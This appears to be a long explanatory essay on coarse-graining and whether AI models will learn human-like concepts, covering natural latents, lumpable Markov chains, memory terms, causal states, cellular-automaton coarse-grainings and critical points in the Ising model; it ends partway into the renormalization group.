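# Systems that resist coarse-graining, and whether AI models will share human concepts of them

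## What coarse-graining is, and why shared concepts may depend on it

Coarse-graining means replacing a detailed description of a system with a less detailed one by grouping, averaging or discarding variables. Physicists use it to get from atoms to temperature and pressure, and anyone who describes an economy without listing every purchase does much the same. In recent years, some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, have applied the idea to concepts. They argue that if the world itself determines which summaries are good, people and AI models that learn about it should end up with many of the same concepts.

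The standard example of coarse-graining is a gas. A few litres of helium contain about 10²³ atoms, and a full description would list the position and velocity of each one. But once the gas has settled, its energy, volume and number of atoms are nearly all you need to predict what it does next. Its pressure is two-thirds of the energy divided by the volume, regardless of where the individual atoms are. If someone slowly halves the volume of an insulated cylinder of helium, the energy rises by about 59 per cent, and knowing the velocity of each atom would not noticeably improve that prediction.

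In *General Principles of Classical Thermodynamics*, the opening part of his textbook, Herbert Callen traces this simplicity to the slowness and coarseness of ordinary measurement. A camera shutter stays open for about a hundredth of a second, while an atom at the end of a metal bar vibrates once every 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, so a photograph of the bar averages over some ten trillion vibrations. The smallest volume that visible light can resolve also holds about a billion atoms. Callen illustrates the effect with a row of nine atoms joined by springs, whose motion is a mixture of short and long wave patterns. The short patterns vanish in a blurred view because neighbouring atoms move in opposing ways and their movements cancel. The longest pattern, in which the whole row stretches and shrinks, stays visible, and its size is the length of the row. In three dimensions, the corresponding visible quantity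 is the volume. The invisible patterns still hold energy, and heat is energy that flows into or out of them.

Blunt instruments explain why people end up with few numbers. They do not explain why those few numbers should predict anything, and plenty of averages predict very little. So it helps to keep two ideas apart. Coarse-graining is any rule f that turns a detailed state x into a less detailed one, f(x), with many detailed states sharing the same result. Density is a simple case, which the textbook *Equilibrium and Non-Equilibrium Statistical Thermodynamics* writes out as a formula: count the molecules in a small box and divide by the volume of the box. A low-dimensional summary has to meet a higher standard. It is a few numbers, computed from the system, that keep the information needed for some set of predictions. If Z is the thing to predict, the requirement is

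P(Z | x) = P(Z | f(x)),

or something close to it: anyone who knows the summary predicts Z as well as someone who knows everything. The choice of Z matters a great deal here. Temperature is an excellent summary for predicting pressure and a useless one for predicting where a particular atom will be.

A good summary can also be summarized further. *Natural Abstractions*, an outside review by Erik, Leon and Lawrence of the research discussed below, gives the example of a computer chip. An engineer can ignore the electrons and track voltages, then ignore the exact voltages and treat the chip as a logical circuit, losing almost nothing at each step that matters for predicting the output. Discarding the same amount of information at random would remove crucial details and keep useless ones.

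### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that the world has low-dimensional summaries which humans and many other learning systems come to use. Its main author, the alignment researcher John Wentworth, broke it into three parts in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (johnswentworth, 2021). Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system can hold all the information that is relevant far away. Human-compatibility is the claim that people use these summaries in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that minds and learning machines of many different designs learn and use approximately the same summaries.

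Any of the three claims could be false while the others hold. The world might have excellent summaries that people never noticed, or people might all use the same summaries only because their brains are alike. Wentworth therefore proposed testing the claims separately. Simulating a realistic system in detail would show whether the information that reaches distant parts is low-dimensional, and whether a person would recognise it as a familiar concept. To test convergence, a researcher would train a predictor in a simulated world whose summaries are already known, then look for those summaries inside the predictor.

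Alignment researchers care whether AI models share human concepts because people's wishes concern things like friends and trees, not arrangements of particles. To act on those wishes, an AI system needs some internal version of the same concepts. If models form these concepts without special effort, researchers can hope to find them inside a model and use them to direct its behaviour. Otherwise, much of the work of alignment would be teaching models the concepts.

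The informal argument for the hypothesis starts with which details of a system affect things far away. Erik and colleagues describe a mouse running from a cat. The mouse could never predict the effects of each hair's movement on the cat, because noise swamps them almost at once, but the cat's position and direction have lasting effects. A dog, person or robot watching the cat would also do well to track its position and direction, even with entirely different goals. The same argument applies to the gas, because chaotic motion scrambles nearly everything except the conserved quantities. The post *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* claims that even a superintelligence could realistically do no better than measure the energy and predict from that.

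Wentworth also has a theorem that he calls the Telephone Theorem, after the children's game. It concerns a series of nested shells around an object, arranged so that any information about the object in an outer shell must have come through the inner ones. The amount of information cannot increase from one shell to the next, so it approaches a limit. In that limit, all the remaining information is carried by quantities that are exactly equal from shell to shell. This is a strong result, but it concerns infinite distance, and as Erik and colleagues point out, most useful concepts apply at finite distances. For example, the speed at which a gear turns matters to someone standing a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy.

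### Natural latents

Two minds that make the same predictions do not necessarily share concepts. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous the problem that two theories can agree on every observation and have nothing in common internally. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell give a toy version. Alice thinks that a long string of numbers came from repeated rolls of a biased die, while Bob models the same numbers with a large, messy neural network. Their predictions match, but that leaves open whether anything in Bob's network corresponds to what Alice calls the bias of the die.

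Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, show when the answer must be yes. A latent is a variable in a model that helps explain the observations but is not directly observed, like the bias in Alice's model. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observable parts of the world and Λ a latent. Their theory requires two conditions.

The first is mediation. A latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once its value is known:

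P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

Λ accounts for all of the dependence between the two parts. In the simple case of the die, someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about the next hundred rolls from the last hundred.

The other condition, redundancy, requires that each part on its own be enough to work out the latent. There must be functions f₁ and f₂ such that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1.

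Exact equality is rare outside mathematics, so Wentworth and Lorell also allow an approximate version, H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε. Here H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about Λ after seeing one of the parts. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

A natural latent is a latent that meets both conditions. Temperature is the standard example. Suppose two chunks of a gas at equilibrium are each large enough to give a good temperature reading and are not too close together. A reading from either chunk gives the temperature of both, so temperature is redundant. Given the temperature, the detailed motions in one chunk are nearly independent of those in the other, so temperature also mediates. The two parts can also be the same system at two different times. Any quantity that stays fixed while everything else gets thoroughly mixed is then a natural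 latent between the earlier and later states.

The central theorem concerns two latents, which may come from two different minds. If Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and another latent Λ′ is redundant across them, then Λ determines Λ′. In the exact case, the proof goes as follows. Once the value of Λ is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both always equal Λ′, by redundancy. If Λ′ could still take more than one value, learning f₁(X₁) would reveal f₂(X₂), which contradicts their independence. So each value of Λ allows only one value of Λ′.

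Wentworth and Lorell describe this in terms of information flow. All the information that X₁ and X₂ share has to pass through the mediator, and a redundant latent contains only shared information, so the mediator must contain that latent.

With approximate conditions the conclusion degrades gently:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂).

The term I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) measures, in bits, how much information X₁ and X₂ still share once Λ is known, and it is zero when mediation is exact. The other two terms are the errors in redundancy. The sum comes from splitting the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once Λ is known into the part that X₁ would remove and the part it would leave. The part it would leave is at most H(Λ′ | X₁). The part it would remove is also small, because X₂ nearly determines Λ′. Apart from the small amount that X₂ leaves undetermined, X₁ can give information about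 Λ′ only by giving information about X₂, and mediation limits that. The post *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a compact proof along these lines, without the diagrams that Wentworth and Lorell use.

This result implies that natural latents can be translated between minds. Suppose Alice has a natural latent over X₁ and X₂. Bob makes the same predictions about those two parts, and his model contains a latent that explains the dependence between them. Bob's latent is a mediator and Alice's is redundant, so Bob's determines Alice's, whatever the rest of his model is like. Alice's latent is a function of X₁, so it has a definite value in Bob's model even if he has never thought about it. In the die example, an investigator might find a set of activations (the internal values that a neural network computes) that make the first hundred numbers independent of the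 next hundred. Those activations must then encode the bias, possibly along with much else. If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent determines the other, so they are the same variable under different labels.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that Alice's latent must satisfy the redundancy condition to have this guarantee. Bob could explain the dependence by using a complete copy of X₁ as his latent. The copy is a valid mediator because, once X₁ is known, it has no remaining variation that could correlate with X₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's, it must then be determined by X₁ alone. Bob could equally copy X₂, so Alice's latent must also be determined by X₂ alone. Together these requirements are the redundancy condition, so among latents that explain the dependence, the natural ones are exactly those guaranteed to translate.

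### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example of the theorem using a coin. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which records only whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times and takes the median again.

Let X₁ and X₂ be the two batches. The bias mediates between them with zero error, because the flips are independent given the bias. The median of the first batch is the redundant latent. Carol can compute it from the first batch with no error. From the second batch she can only guess it, though her guess is nearly always right. Calculated exactly over all possible head counts, her remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits. By symmetry, someone who has seen no flips has about one bit of uncertainty about the median, so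 the second batch removes roughly 94 per cent of it.

A rough check gives the same answer. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the two medians are likely to disagree only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. That happens about 6 per cent of the time. In those cases the median is close to a fair toss, which carries one bit, so the average over all cases is about 0.06 bits.

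The general form of the theorem counts the redundancy error twice, once for each batch, which gives a bound of 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Somebody who knows the bias is therefore at most about 0.12 bits short of knowing Carol's first median. The bound is looser than necessary here because the error for the first batch is zero. Keeping the two errors separate, as in the inequality above, lowers the bound to 0.058 bits.

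The median is redundant, but it is not a natural latent, because it does not mediate. If the first batch contains 900 heads, the second will probably contain about 900 as well, which you could not predict from knowing only that most flips were heads. The bias mediates perfectly, but no batch of flips reveals its exact value. Wentworth and Lorell treat the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent when there are many rolls. Whether it qualifies depends on how strictly redundancy is defined. A looser definition from their earlier work, which they call stochastic, requires only that either part give about the same information about the latent, even if its precise value stays uncertain. The stricter definition, which they call deterministic, is the one stated above in terms of entropies, and it leads to much cleaner results about translation.

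In the exact case, a latent of the looser kind always guarantees one of the stricter kind. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, published in 2025 (∃ means "there exists"), Wentworth and Lorell gave a proof that this also holds in the approximate case, to a similar accuracy. One step was invalid and they could not repair it, but a year later they announced a new proof.

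### When there is no natural latent

None of this shows that natural latents are common. Wentworth and Lorell say that a natural latent "does not always exist", either exactly or to within a given error. They also state that an exact one exists if and only if the two parts are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint, which is an equation f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) that always holds between them.

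Two postcards from the same print run, with unrelated messages on the back, meet the condition. The picture is an exact natural latent because either card is enough to identify it and, once it is known, neither card helps in guessing the message on the other.

Let X₁ and X₂ be single flips of Carol's coin. The probability of two heads is 1/3, of two tails 1/3, and of each mixed result 1/6. Since all four combinations can occur, only a constant function of the first flip always equals a function of the second. A constant carries no information, so it could mediate only if the flips were already independent, and then each combination would have probability 1/4. The bias explains the dependence between the flips, but no natural latent exists. Batches of 1,000 flips fail the exact test for the same reason, but they are long enough for Carol to estimate the bias closely from either one, which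 makes approximate redundancy possible.

The guarantee of translation also assumes that both minds divide the world into the same parts. Erik and colleagues give the example of two particles that are always on the same side of some point, either left or right. If someone describes the pair by the particles' two positions, either position is enough to tell which side they are on. Physicists often use the pair's centre of mass and the separation between the particles instead, which removes this redundancy because the separation doesn't indicate the side. Both descriptions are correct, and neither is obviously the right place to start looking for concepts.

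Shared concepts are useful in practice only if there is a small summary that keeps working. A summary can fail because it is too large, because it is not closed, or because it stops working when conditions or users change.

Two prints of a detailed photograph have a natural latent, the photograph itself. Nothing smaller makes the prints independent, so the "summary" is as large as either print. The theorem applies with no error, but a mind with limited memory gains nothing from it. Erik and colleagues note that no theorem in this line of work yet shows that the summaries of real systems are small.

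A summary of a system is closed if its present value predicts its future values as well as the system's full detail or the summary's own past would. The energy, volume and number of atoms of a sealed gas that has settled form a closed summary. A map of the smoke in a room is not closed, because it leaves out which way the air is moving. Someone with two maps made a second apart could forecast the next one much better than someone with only the latest, which is a sign that a single map is missing something.

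The logical description of a chip predicts its output very well until the chip overheats and the exact voltages start to matter again. A summary of people can also stop working once they learn that it is in use. Suppose a bank sums up each applicant by the number of loans they have repaid on time. This number may predict defaults quite well at first, but once applicants find out, some will take out small loans just to repay them, and the number will become a worse predictor.

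## How to test whether a system has a small, self-contained summary

For one kind of system, checking whether a summary is closed takes only arithmetic. A Markov chain moves at random between a set of states, and the probabilities for its next move depend only on the state it is in now. Suppose someone coarse-grains a chain by sorting its states into groups and recording only the group. The chain is lumpable for that grouping if every state in a group has the same chance of moving to each other group. In symbols, for any two states x and x′ in the same group and any other group G,

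P(next state is in G | x) = P(next state is in G | x′).

When this holds, the current group predicts the next group as well as the exact state would. Here is a chain for which it doesn't hold:

| From | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Merging A and B fails the condition, because the system moves to C a tenth of the time from A and half the time from B. When the system leaves C, it is equally likely to arrive in A or B, so its chance of returning to C on the next step is the average of 0.1 and 0.5, which is 0.30. If it doesn't return, it is probably in A, since most systems in A stay there and half of those in B leave for C. Its chance of moving to C on the next step is then 0.243. If it again doesn't return, the chance drops to 0.209, and it keeps falling towards 0.176.

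Someone who knows only that the system is in the merged group can't tell which of these figures to use. The long-run average is 0.22, which is too low for a system that has just arrived and too high for one that has been there for a while. To get a more accurate figure, they need to remember how long ago the system was last in C. If A and B each had a 0.3 chance of moving to C, they wouldn't need to know this.

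### Where the memory comes from

In the 1960s the physicists Robert Zwanzig and Hazime Mori gave this problem a general form by rewriting the exact equations of a detailed system as equations for a few chosen variables. The new equations have a closed part that depends only on the variables' present values, a memory term that depends on their past values, and a noise term that depends on the initial values of everything left out.

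Two variables are enough to show how this works. Let x be the one to keep and y the one to discard, with

dx/dt = −ax + by and dy/dt = cx − dy.

Solving the equation for y gives

y(t) = c ∫₀ᵗ e^(−ds) x(t−s) ds + e^(−dt) y(0).

So y carries a record of where x has been, in which older values count for less. Putting this into the equation for x removes y altogether:

dx/dt = −ax(t) + bc ∫₀ᵗ e^(−ds) x(t−s) ds + b e^(−dt) y(0).

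The integral is the memory term. The last term contains y(0), which someone who tracks only x does not know. With one discarded variable, this last term is an unknown contribution that decays, but with 10²³ discarded variables it looks like random noise.

The factor e^(−ds) also sets the length of the memory, because values of x from much longer ago than 1/d contribute little to the integral. If x barely changes over that time, x(t−s) is nearly the same as x(t), and the integral is about x(t)/d. The memory term then becomes part of the closed part, and dx/dt depends only on the present value of x, apart from a brief disturbance at the start. Physicists say the timescales are separated when the discarded variables settle down long before the retained ones change noticeably. For example, a molecule in ordinary air collides billions of times a second, so when a piston moves slowly, the gas adjusts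 to each new volume before the volume changes much further.

Quanta Magazine's *The New Math of How Large-Scale Order Emerges* describes a random walk through a city that works in the same way. There are many streets within each neighbourhood and few between neighbourhoods, so a walker tends to wander all over one neighbourhood before finding a way out, and the street where they started makes little difference to where they go next. In the three-state chain, however, a visit to the merged group lasts only four or five steps on average, and the memory takes a few steps to fade, so it matters for most of the visit.

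Physical systems often have well-separated timescales, but other systems may not. Rizi (2025) argues in *What is emergence, after all?* that summaries of biological, cognitive and social systems tend to retain memory of past configurations, which makes the summaries' equations more complicated. Rizi presents this as a general view and doesn't measure how long the memory lasts in any particular system.

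### Repairing a summary that is not closed

When a summary needs memory, an observer can either record the system's past or measure an additional variable. For a magnet, the two are equivalent. How a piece of iron responds to a magnetic field depends on the fields it has been in before, but an observer who measures its present magnetization can ignore that history. Shalizi and Moore use this example, among others, in *What Is a Macrostate?* to explain where the variables of thermodynamics come from.

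Their account uses causal states, an idea from a theory of prediction that the physicist James Crutchfield and others have developed since 1989. Two histories of a system belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could happen next:

h ~ h′ if and only if P(future | h) = P(future | h′).

Causal states group a system's histories into as few classes as possible without losing predictive power. Any other grouping that predicts as well must make all the same distinctions, and may add unnecessary ones. The causal states also form a Markov chain, so once the current state is known, the earlier history does not improve predictions.

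There can still be surprisingly many causal states. Suppose a forecaster sees only whether the three-state system is in C or in the merged group. The chance of returning to C is different for each number of steps since the last visit, so each number is a separate causal state. The three-state chain therefore has infinitely many causal states. In practice, counting up to five or six steps would give nearly perfect forecasts, and an instrument that could tell A from B would make the counting unnecessary.

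Shalizi and Moore define macrostates by a procedure of this kind. Observers start with whatever they can measure and care about. If the past of those measurements helps predict their future, the observers add distinctions until it no longer does. The macrostates are the coarsest refinement that reaches this point. Each set of starting measurements has only one such refinement, which is determined by the physics of the system.

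This supports part of the natural abstraction hypothesis. Two minds that start from the same measurements and want to predict them as well as possible are looking for the same macrostates. If they start from different measurements, the macrostates may differ. Shalizi and Moore give the example of a fluid, which engineers can describe by its density at every point or by its totals, depending on the question they want to answer. Both descriptions can be closed.

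Sometimes the procedure removes distinctions. In some liquid crystals, rod-shaped molecules line up along a common axis, but turning a rod end over end changes nothing, so a record of which way each rod "pointed" would be random. The time between measurements also matters. Shalizi and Moore note that if someone measures the pressure and energy of a litre of gas once a year, each reading is useless for predicting the next.

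In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) study closure by asking when a more detailed description would add nothing. Their main example is software, which runs the same way whatever the individual electrons in the chip are doing.

To test a summary, Rosas and colleagues compare two ideal predictors of the summary's future. One has the summary's past, and the other has the past of the whole system in full detail. If the detailed predictor does no better, the summary is informationally closed. This requirement is weaker than the sense of "closed" used so far, because the prediction can use the summary's past states as well as its current one. One photograph of a pendulum doesn't show which way it is swinging, but two taken a moment apart do, and a list of all its atoms would then barely improve the prediction. The merged chain fails even this weaker test. Someone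 who knows only the merged chain's past can only put the chance of moving to C somewhere between 0.176 and 0.30, while someone who can see the exact state knows that the chance is either 0.1 or 0.5.

Rosas and colleagues also define causal and computational closure. A level is causally closed if you can control what happens at that level by setting only its own variables. It is computationally closed if the simplest machine that reproduces its behaviour is a coarse-grained version of the machine for the level below. According to *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across several sciences, Rosas and colleagues proved that informational and causal closure are equivalent, and that both are stricter than computational closure.

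Living things often pass such tests only some of the time. Quanta Magazine contrasts the heart, whose cells pump together despite large differences in their chemistry, with a genetic disease caused by a single wrong letter of DNA. A doctor can usually ignore molecular details, but examining the whole organ may not reveal in advance when they matter.

### How large the summary has to be

An observer can always achieve closure by keeping more information, so a closed summary is not necessarily small. Shalizi and Moore discuss spin glasses, magnetic materials in which the interactions between atoms conflict, so no arrangement satisfies them all. Such a material has a vast number of nearly stable arrangements and moves between them at very different speeds. Its response to an oscillating magnetic field can vary across sixteen orders of magnitude in frequency. Tracking the probability of each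 nearly stable arrangement eliminates the memory, but it requires an enormous number of variables.

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, found a way to put a lower limit on the size of a summary. They define predictive information as the number of bits that the past of a series gives about its future. Let S(N) be the entropy of N observations in a row. What they reveal about the next N′ observations is

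S(N) + S(N′) − S(N + N′).

For a long series, entropy is roughly proportional to length, so S(N) = S₀N + S₁(N), where S₁(N) grows more slowly than N. The proportional parts cancel when we calculate predictive information, so the information the series gives about its entire future is just S₁(N). As the series gets longer, this becomes a shrinking share of the total, and nearly all the data are useless for prediction.

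Any summary that predicts as well as the full past must contain at least S₁(N) bits. Bialek and colleagues found that S₁(N) can behave in very different ways, and illustrated this with simulated chains of a billion "spins", each pointing up or down. In the simplest chain, each spin influences its neighbours with a fixed strength. Only the last spin matters for predicting the next one, so S₁ stays constant however many spins have been observed. The predictive information of any Markov chain with M states is at most log₂ M bits.

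For another chain, they reset the strength at random every 400,000 spins. Now a longer stretch helps, because it gives a better estimate of the current strength, and S₁ grows with the logarithm of N. The same happens whenever an observer is learning a fixed number of unknown parameters. With K of them, S₁ grows as

(K/2) log₂ N.

The error in each estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so every fourfold increase in the data justifies one more binary digit per parameter. For Carol's coin, whose only parameter is its bias, the formula gives about 5 bits after a thousand flips and 10 after a million. The summary gets longer only because that one number is written more precisely, so logarithmic growth suggests that a low-dimensional summary exists.

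Their last chain also had random influences between distant spins, which weakened with distance. Longer stretches kept revealing fainter influences from further away, and S₁ grew as a power of N. If S₁ grows as the square root of N, for example, a hundred times as much data requires a summary ten times as large. Learning a smooth curve of unknown shape is similar, since more data always reveal finer wiggles. Bialek and colleagues see hints that language belongs in this class too. No list of fixed length can fully summarize such a system, so a mind with limited memory has to leave out something useful, and different minds could leave out different things.

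Constant or slow growth doesn't prove that a small summary exists, because S₁ is only a lower bound on the statistical complexity, Shalizi and Moore's term for the amount of information needed to specify the causal state. For a gas the two are close. In a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure, the internal energy still fluctuates slightly. Specifying it takes 33.3 bits, and 28.9 of those bits help to predict its value a millisecond later. A full description of the atoms takes about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and only half of those help to predict the atoms even a nanosecond ahead.

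### Conserved or lost

Wentworth's Telephone Theorem shows that information passed along a chain is, in the long run, either conserved or lost, but it does not guarantee that summaries are small. In such a chain X₀, X₁, X₂, …, each link depends on earlier ones only through the link just before it. The theorem's nested shells are one case. Once the information about X₀ has levelled off, one more link loses almost none of it, so Xₙ and Xₙ₊₁ give almost the same probabilities for X₀. Those probabilities can serve as the summary at each link, and Erik and colleagues prove that the summaries converge.

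Suppose people in a line play a game where they whisper a number from 0 to 99 to the next person. Each player adds a random even number to what they heard and whispers the last two digits of the result. However long the line is, the last player can tell only whether the first number was odd or even, which is a tiny summary. If each player instead copied out a whole book without mistakes, the whole book would survive. The theorem applies to both games and does not limit how much survives.

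After proving the theorem, Wentworth wrote that his claim about low-dimensional summaries was "basically proven", although he added that he had not yet dealt with their dimension. Erik and colleagues objected that dimension was the whole point of the claim, and Wentworth agreed that he had been overexcited. He had assumed from experience with physics that few quantities would be exactly conserved, but he now thought this was arguably untrue in general. Erik and colleagues believe that our universe has good small summaries at large distances, but they think the evidence comes from examples, not from the theorem.

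They also point out that information can be preserved but unusable in practice. Cryptographers use functions called one-way permutations, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Each output comes from exactly one input, so no information is lost, but nobody has enough computing power to recover the input. Measures like S₁ don't account for how much computation that recovery would take.

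### Computational irreducibility and cellular automata

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if no method of finding its state after a million steps is drastically faster than running it for a million steps. He argues that such systems are common in nature and are the reason scientists struggle to model complex phenomena. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld replied that scientists seldom need a system's exact state, and asked whether irreducible systems might have summaries that are easy to predict.

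They looked for such summaries in elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of black and white cells that all change at once. A cell's new colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule specifies the middle cell's new colour for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, numbered 0 to 255.

To coarse-grain rule A, Israeli and Goldenfeld cut the row into blocks of N cells and chose a function P that replaces each block with a single symbol. They then looked for a rule B for the symbols, such that

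P(Aᴺ(a)) = B(P(a)) for every starting row a.

Running the original rule for N steps and then summarizing must give the same result as summarizing first and running the new rule for one step. This is lumpability without the probabilities, so two rows with the same summary now must have the same summary N steps later. A single exception rules out a choice of P.

Despite this strict condition, they found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic in which black cells are cars that move right whenever the next cell is empty. Grouping its cells into blocks of two gives an exact summary with three symbols, for no cars, one car or two cars. These correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

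Other successes are less useful. Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. If a block of three cells counts as black only when all three are black, the blocks follow rule 128, under which black regions shrink from the edges. This simplifies the system, because changing a few cells within a block can alter the detailed pattern without limit while leaving the summary unchanged. But nearly all the blocks soon turn white, which leaves little to predict. In a random starting row, one block in eight is black. After three steps of rule 146 it is one in 512, and after six it is one in 32,768.

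Rule 110 was the most important case. It is universal, meaning that with the right starting row it can carry out any computation a computer can, and it was the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be irreducible. They found two ways to summarize it. One merges blocks whose differences have no lasting effect. With blocks of twelve cells, this removes only 1,131 of the 4,096 possible symbols, and what remains is as complex as before. The other uses the fact that rule 110 never produces the sequence white, black, white, black, white. It marks each block of five cells that has this pattern, so after one round every block is unmarked and stays that way. This prediction is always correct but, as Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledge, it gives almost no information.

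Israeli and Goldenfeld's longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, gives a better example, a universal automaton with fourteen colours. Albert and Culik designed it but left part of its rule unspecified. Israeli and Goldenfeld completed the rule by having cells keep their colour in the unspecified cases. The resulting automaton has an exact summary with four symbols that never change, which track three kinds of lasting structure in the pattern. So a system can perform any computation and still have large features that are easy to predict.

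The sixteen failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with the versions of them that swap left with right or black with white. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they had failed only because they ran out of computing power. In their random samples of automata with various numbers of colours, the share with some impossible pattern had approached 100 per cent as the blocks got larger, and any impossible pattern gives a trivial summary like the one for rule 110.

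That argument can't apply to the sixteen failures. In each of these rules, changing the colour of the outer neighbour on one particular side always changes the result. For any desired row, we can therefore build an earlier row that produces it, one cell at a time, so no pattern is impossible at any block size. The sixteen rules may still have a more interesting summary, since Rule 150 has the same property and coarse-grains exactly to itself.

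Later searches have left the sixteen rules unresolved. Magiera and Dzwinel (2014), in *A Novel Algorithm for Coarse-Graining of Cellular Automata*, used a faster method and found that the proportion of elementary rules with a coarse-graining rises strongly with block size. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, then searched for every way of coarse-graining one elementary rule into another with blocks of up to seven cells. Trying every possible P would have taken about 10²⁷ years, but their method skips most of the choices that cannot work and ran on a laptop. It found 56 new coarse-grainings, more than half of them of the trivial kind. All 56 used blocks of five or six cells, and extending the search to seven added none. Song and Grochow knew of no way to prove that a rule has no coarse-graining at any block size.

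These results refute the claim that computationally irreducible systems can't be predicted in any respect. Irreducibility rules out a shortcut to the full state, but there may still be a shortcut to something coarser. The coarser thing may not be worth knowing, as rule 110 shows. Failing to find an exact summary also doesn't mean a system is wholly unpredictable, because useful summaries are often approximate or statistical. Rule 30 is one of the sixteen failures, but if you start it from a long random row, you can be confident that about half the cells will be black a million steps later.

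## Critical points: fluctuations at every scale

The forecast for rule 30 works because the cells of a random row are independent, so over a long row the chance excesses of black and white nearly cancel. The parts of many physical systems are independent enough for averaging to work. At a critical point they aren't, because fluctuations in one part are correlated with those in another, however far apart the two are.

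Physicists usually study this with the Ising model, a simplified magnet that Wilhelm Lenz introduced in 1920. Every point of a square grid holds a tiny magnet, or spin, with the value +1 (up) or −1 (down). Neighbouring spins tend to agree, and heat disturbs them. In suitable units, the probability of an arrangement s at temperature T is

P(s) ∝ exp( (1/T) Σ sᵢsⱼ ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of neighbours. An outside magnetic field would add a term that favours one direction. Without a field, the critical temperature is 2/ln(1 + √2), or about 2.27. Above it, up and down spins balance over large areas. Below it, most of the grid settles into the same direction.

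The correlation between two spins is the average of their product, and the correlation length ξ is roughly the distance beyond which they become uncorrelated. Above the critical temperature, the correlation at distance r falls roughly as exp(−r/ξ). At the critical temperature, it falls more slowly, as r^(−1/4) (*Conformal invariance of lattice models*, 2011).

At a distance of 1,000 sites, the exponential factor is e^(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, if ξ is 10. The critical factor at the same distance is about 0.18. Both leave out constants, and the exponential one also leaves out a factor of r^(−1/2), but these make little difference to the comparison.

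The correlation length grows as the temperature approaches the critical value. The exact solution gives a length of 10 sites at about 6 per cent above the critical temperature and 100 sites at about 0.6 per cent above. In a real material, it eventually reaches the size of the sample. *Power-law correction in the probability density function of the critical Ising magnetization* (Camia, El Dakkak and Peccati, 2025) mentions a visible example called critical opalescence, in which a clear fluid turns milky because its density fluctuates at every length, including the wavelength of light.

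### Why no distance is far enough

Wentworth thinks a summary should keep the information that is relevant "far away". In the warm magnet, "far away" means several times ξ. When the correlation between two spins is weak, the information they share is proportional to its square, so with ξ = 10, moving them another 23 sites apart cuts the shared information by a factor of 100. At the critical point, the same reduction requires multiplying their distance by 10,000. The information shared by two single spins does eventually fade, but there is no distance beyond which it is safe to ignore.

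At the critical point, fluctuations in a block's average spin shrink slowly as the block gets larger. A block L sites wide has L² spins. If they were independent, their sum would typically be about L in magnitude, and their average about 1/L. The warm magnet's average also shrinks as 1/L once L is much larger than ξ. At the critical point, each spin has a correlation of about L^(−1/4) with most of the others in its block. Adding up the correlations over all L² × L² pairs gives the sum a variance that grows as L^(15/4), so the sum is typically about L^(15/8) and the average about L^(−1/8). Widening the blocks from 1,000 sites to 100,000 therefore reduces the typical average to 1 per cent of its previous size in the warm magnet, whereas at the critical point it reduces it to 56 per cent.

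The shape of the distribution changes as well. By the central limit theorem, sums of many independent quantities with finite variance follow a bell curve, whose tails fall as exp(−x²/2) in standard units. *Planar Ising magnetization field I* (2012) proves that the critical sum, divided by L^(15/8), converges to a different distribution. Its tails fall as exp(−cx¹⁶) for some constant c, so extreme values are far rarer than under a bell curve. Jona-Lasinio's *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory* describes a critical point as a place where the central limit theorem fails.

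This affects mediation, the requirement that a summary make parts of a system independent of one another. Spins interact only with their neighbours, so the spins along the edge of a block always mediate between that block and everything outside it. But a block 1,000 sites wide has 3,996 edge spins, too many to make a small summary. In the warm magnet, two blocks separated by a few hundred sites are almost independent, so an observer needs no summary to mediate between them.

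At the critical point, a gap of fixed width doesn't achieve this. Along the facing edges, patterns longer than the gap still influence the other side, so the observer needs roughly one number for each stretch of edge as long as the gap, and the list of numbers grows as the blocks get wider. Widening the gap in proportion to the blocks keeps the list short, but then the dependence between the blocks stays the same at every size.

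### The reply from physics

Physicists nevertheless understand critical points very well. Their main tool is the renormalization group, a method of coarse-graining a system repeatedly and tracking how its governing parameters change. At each step, they remove some detail, find the interactions that correctly describe what is left, and shrink the picture so that the remaining sites are as close together as the originals were.

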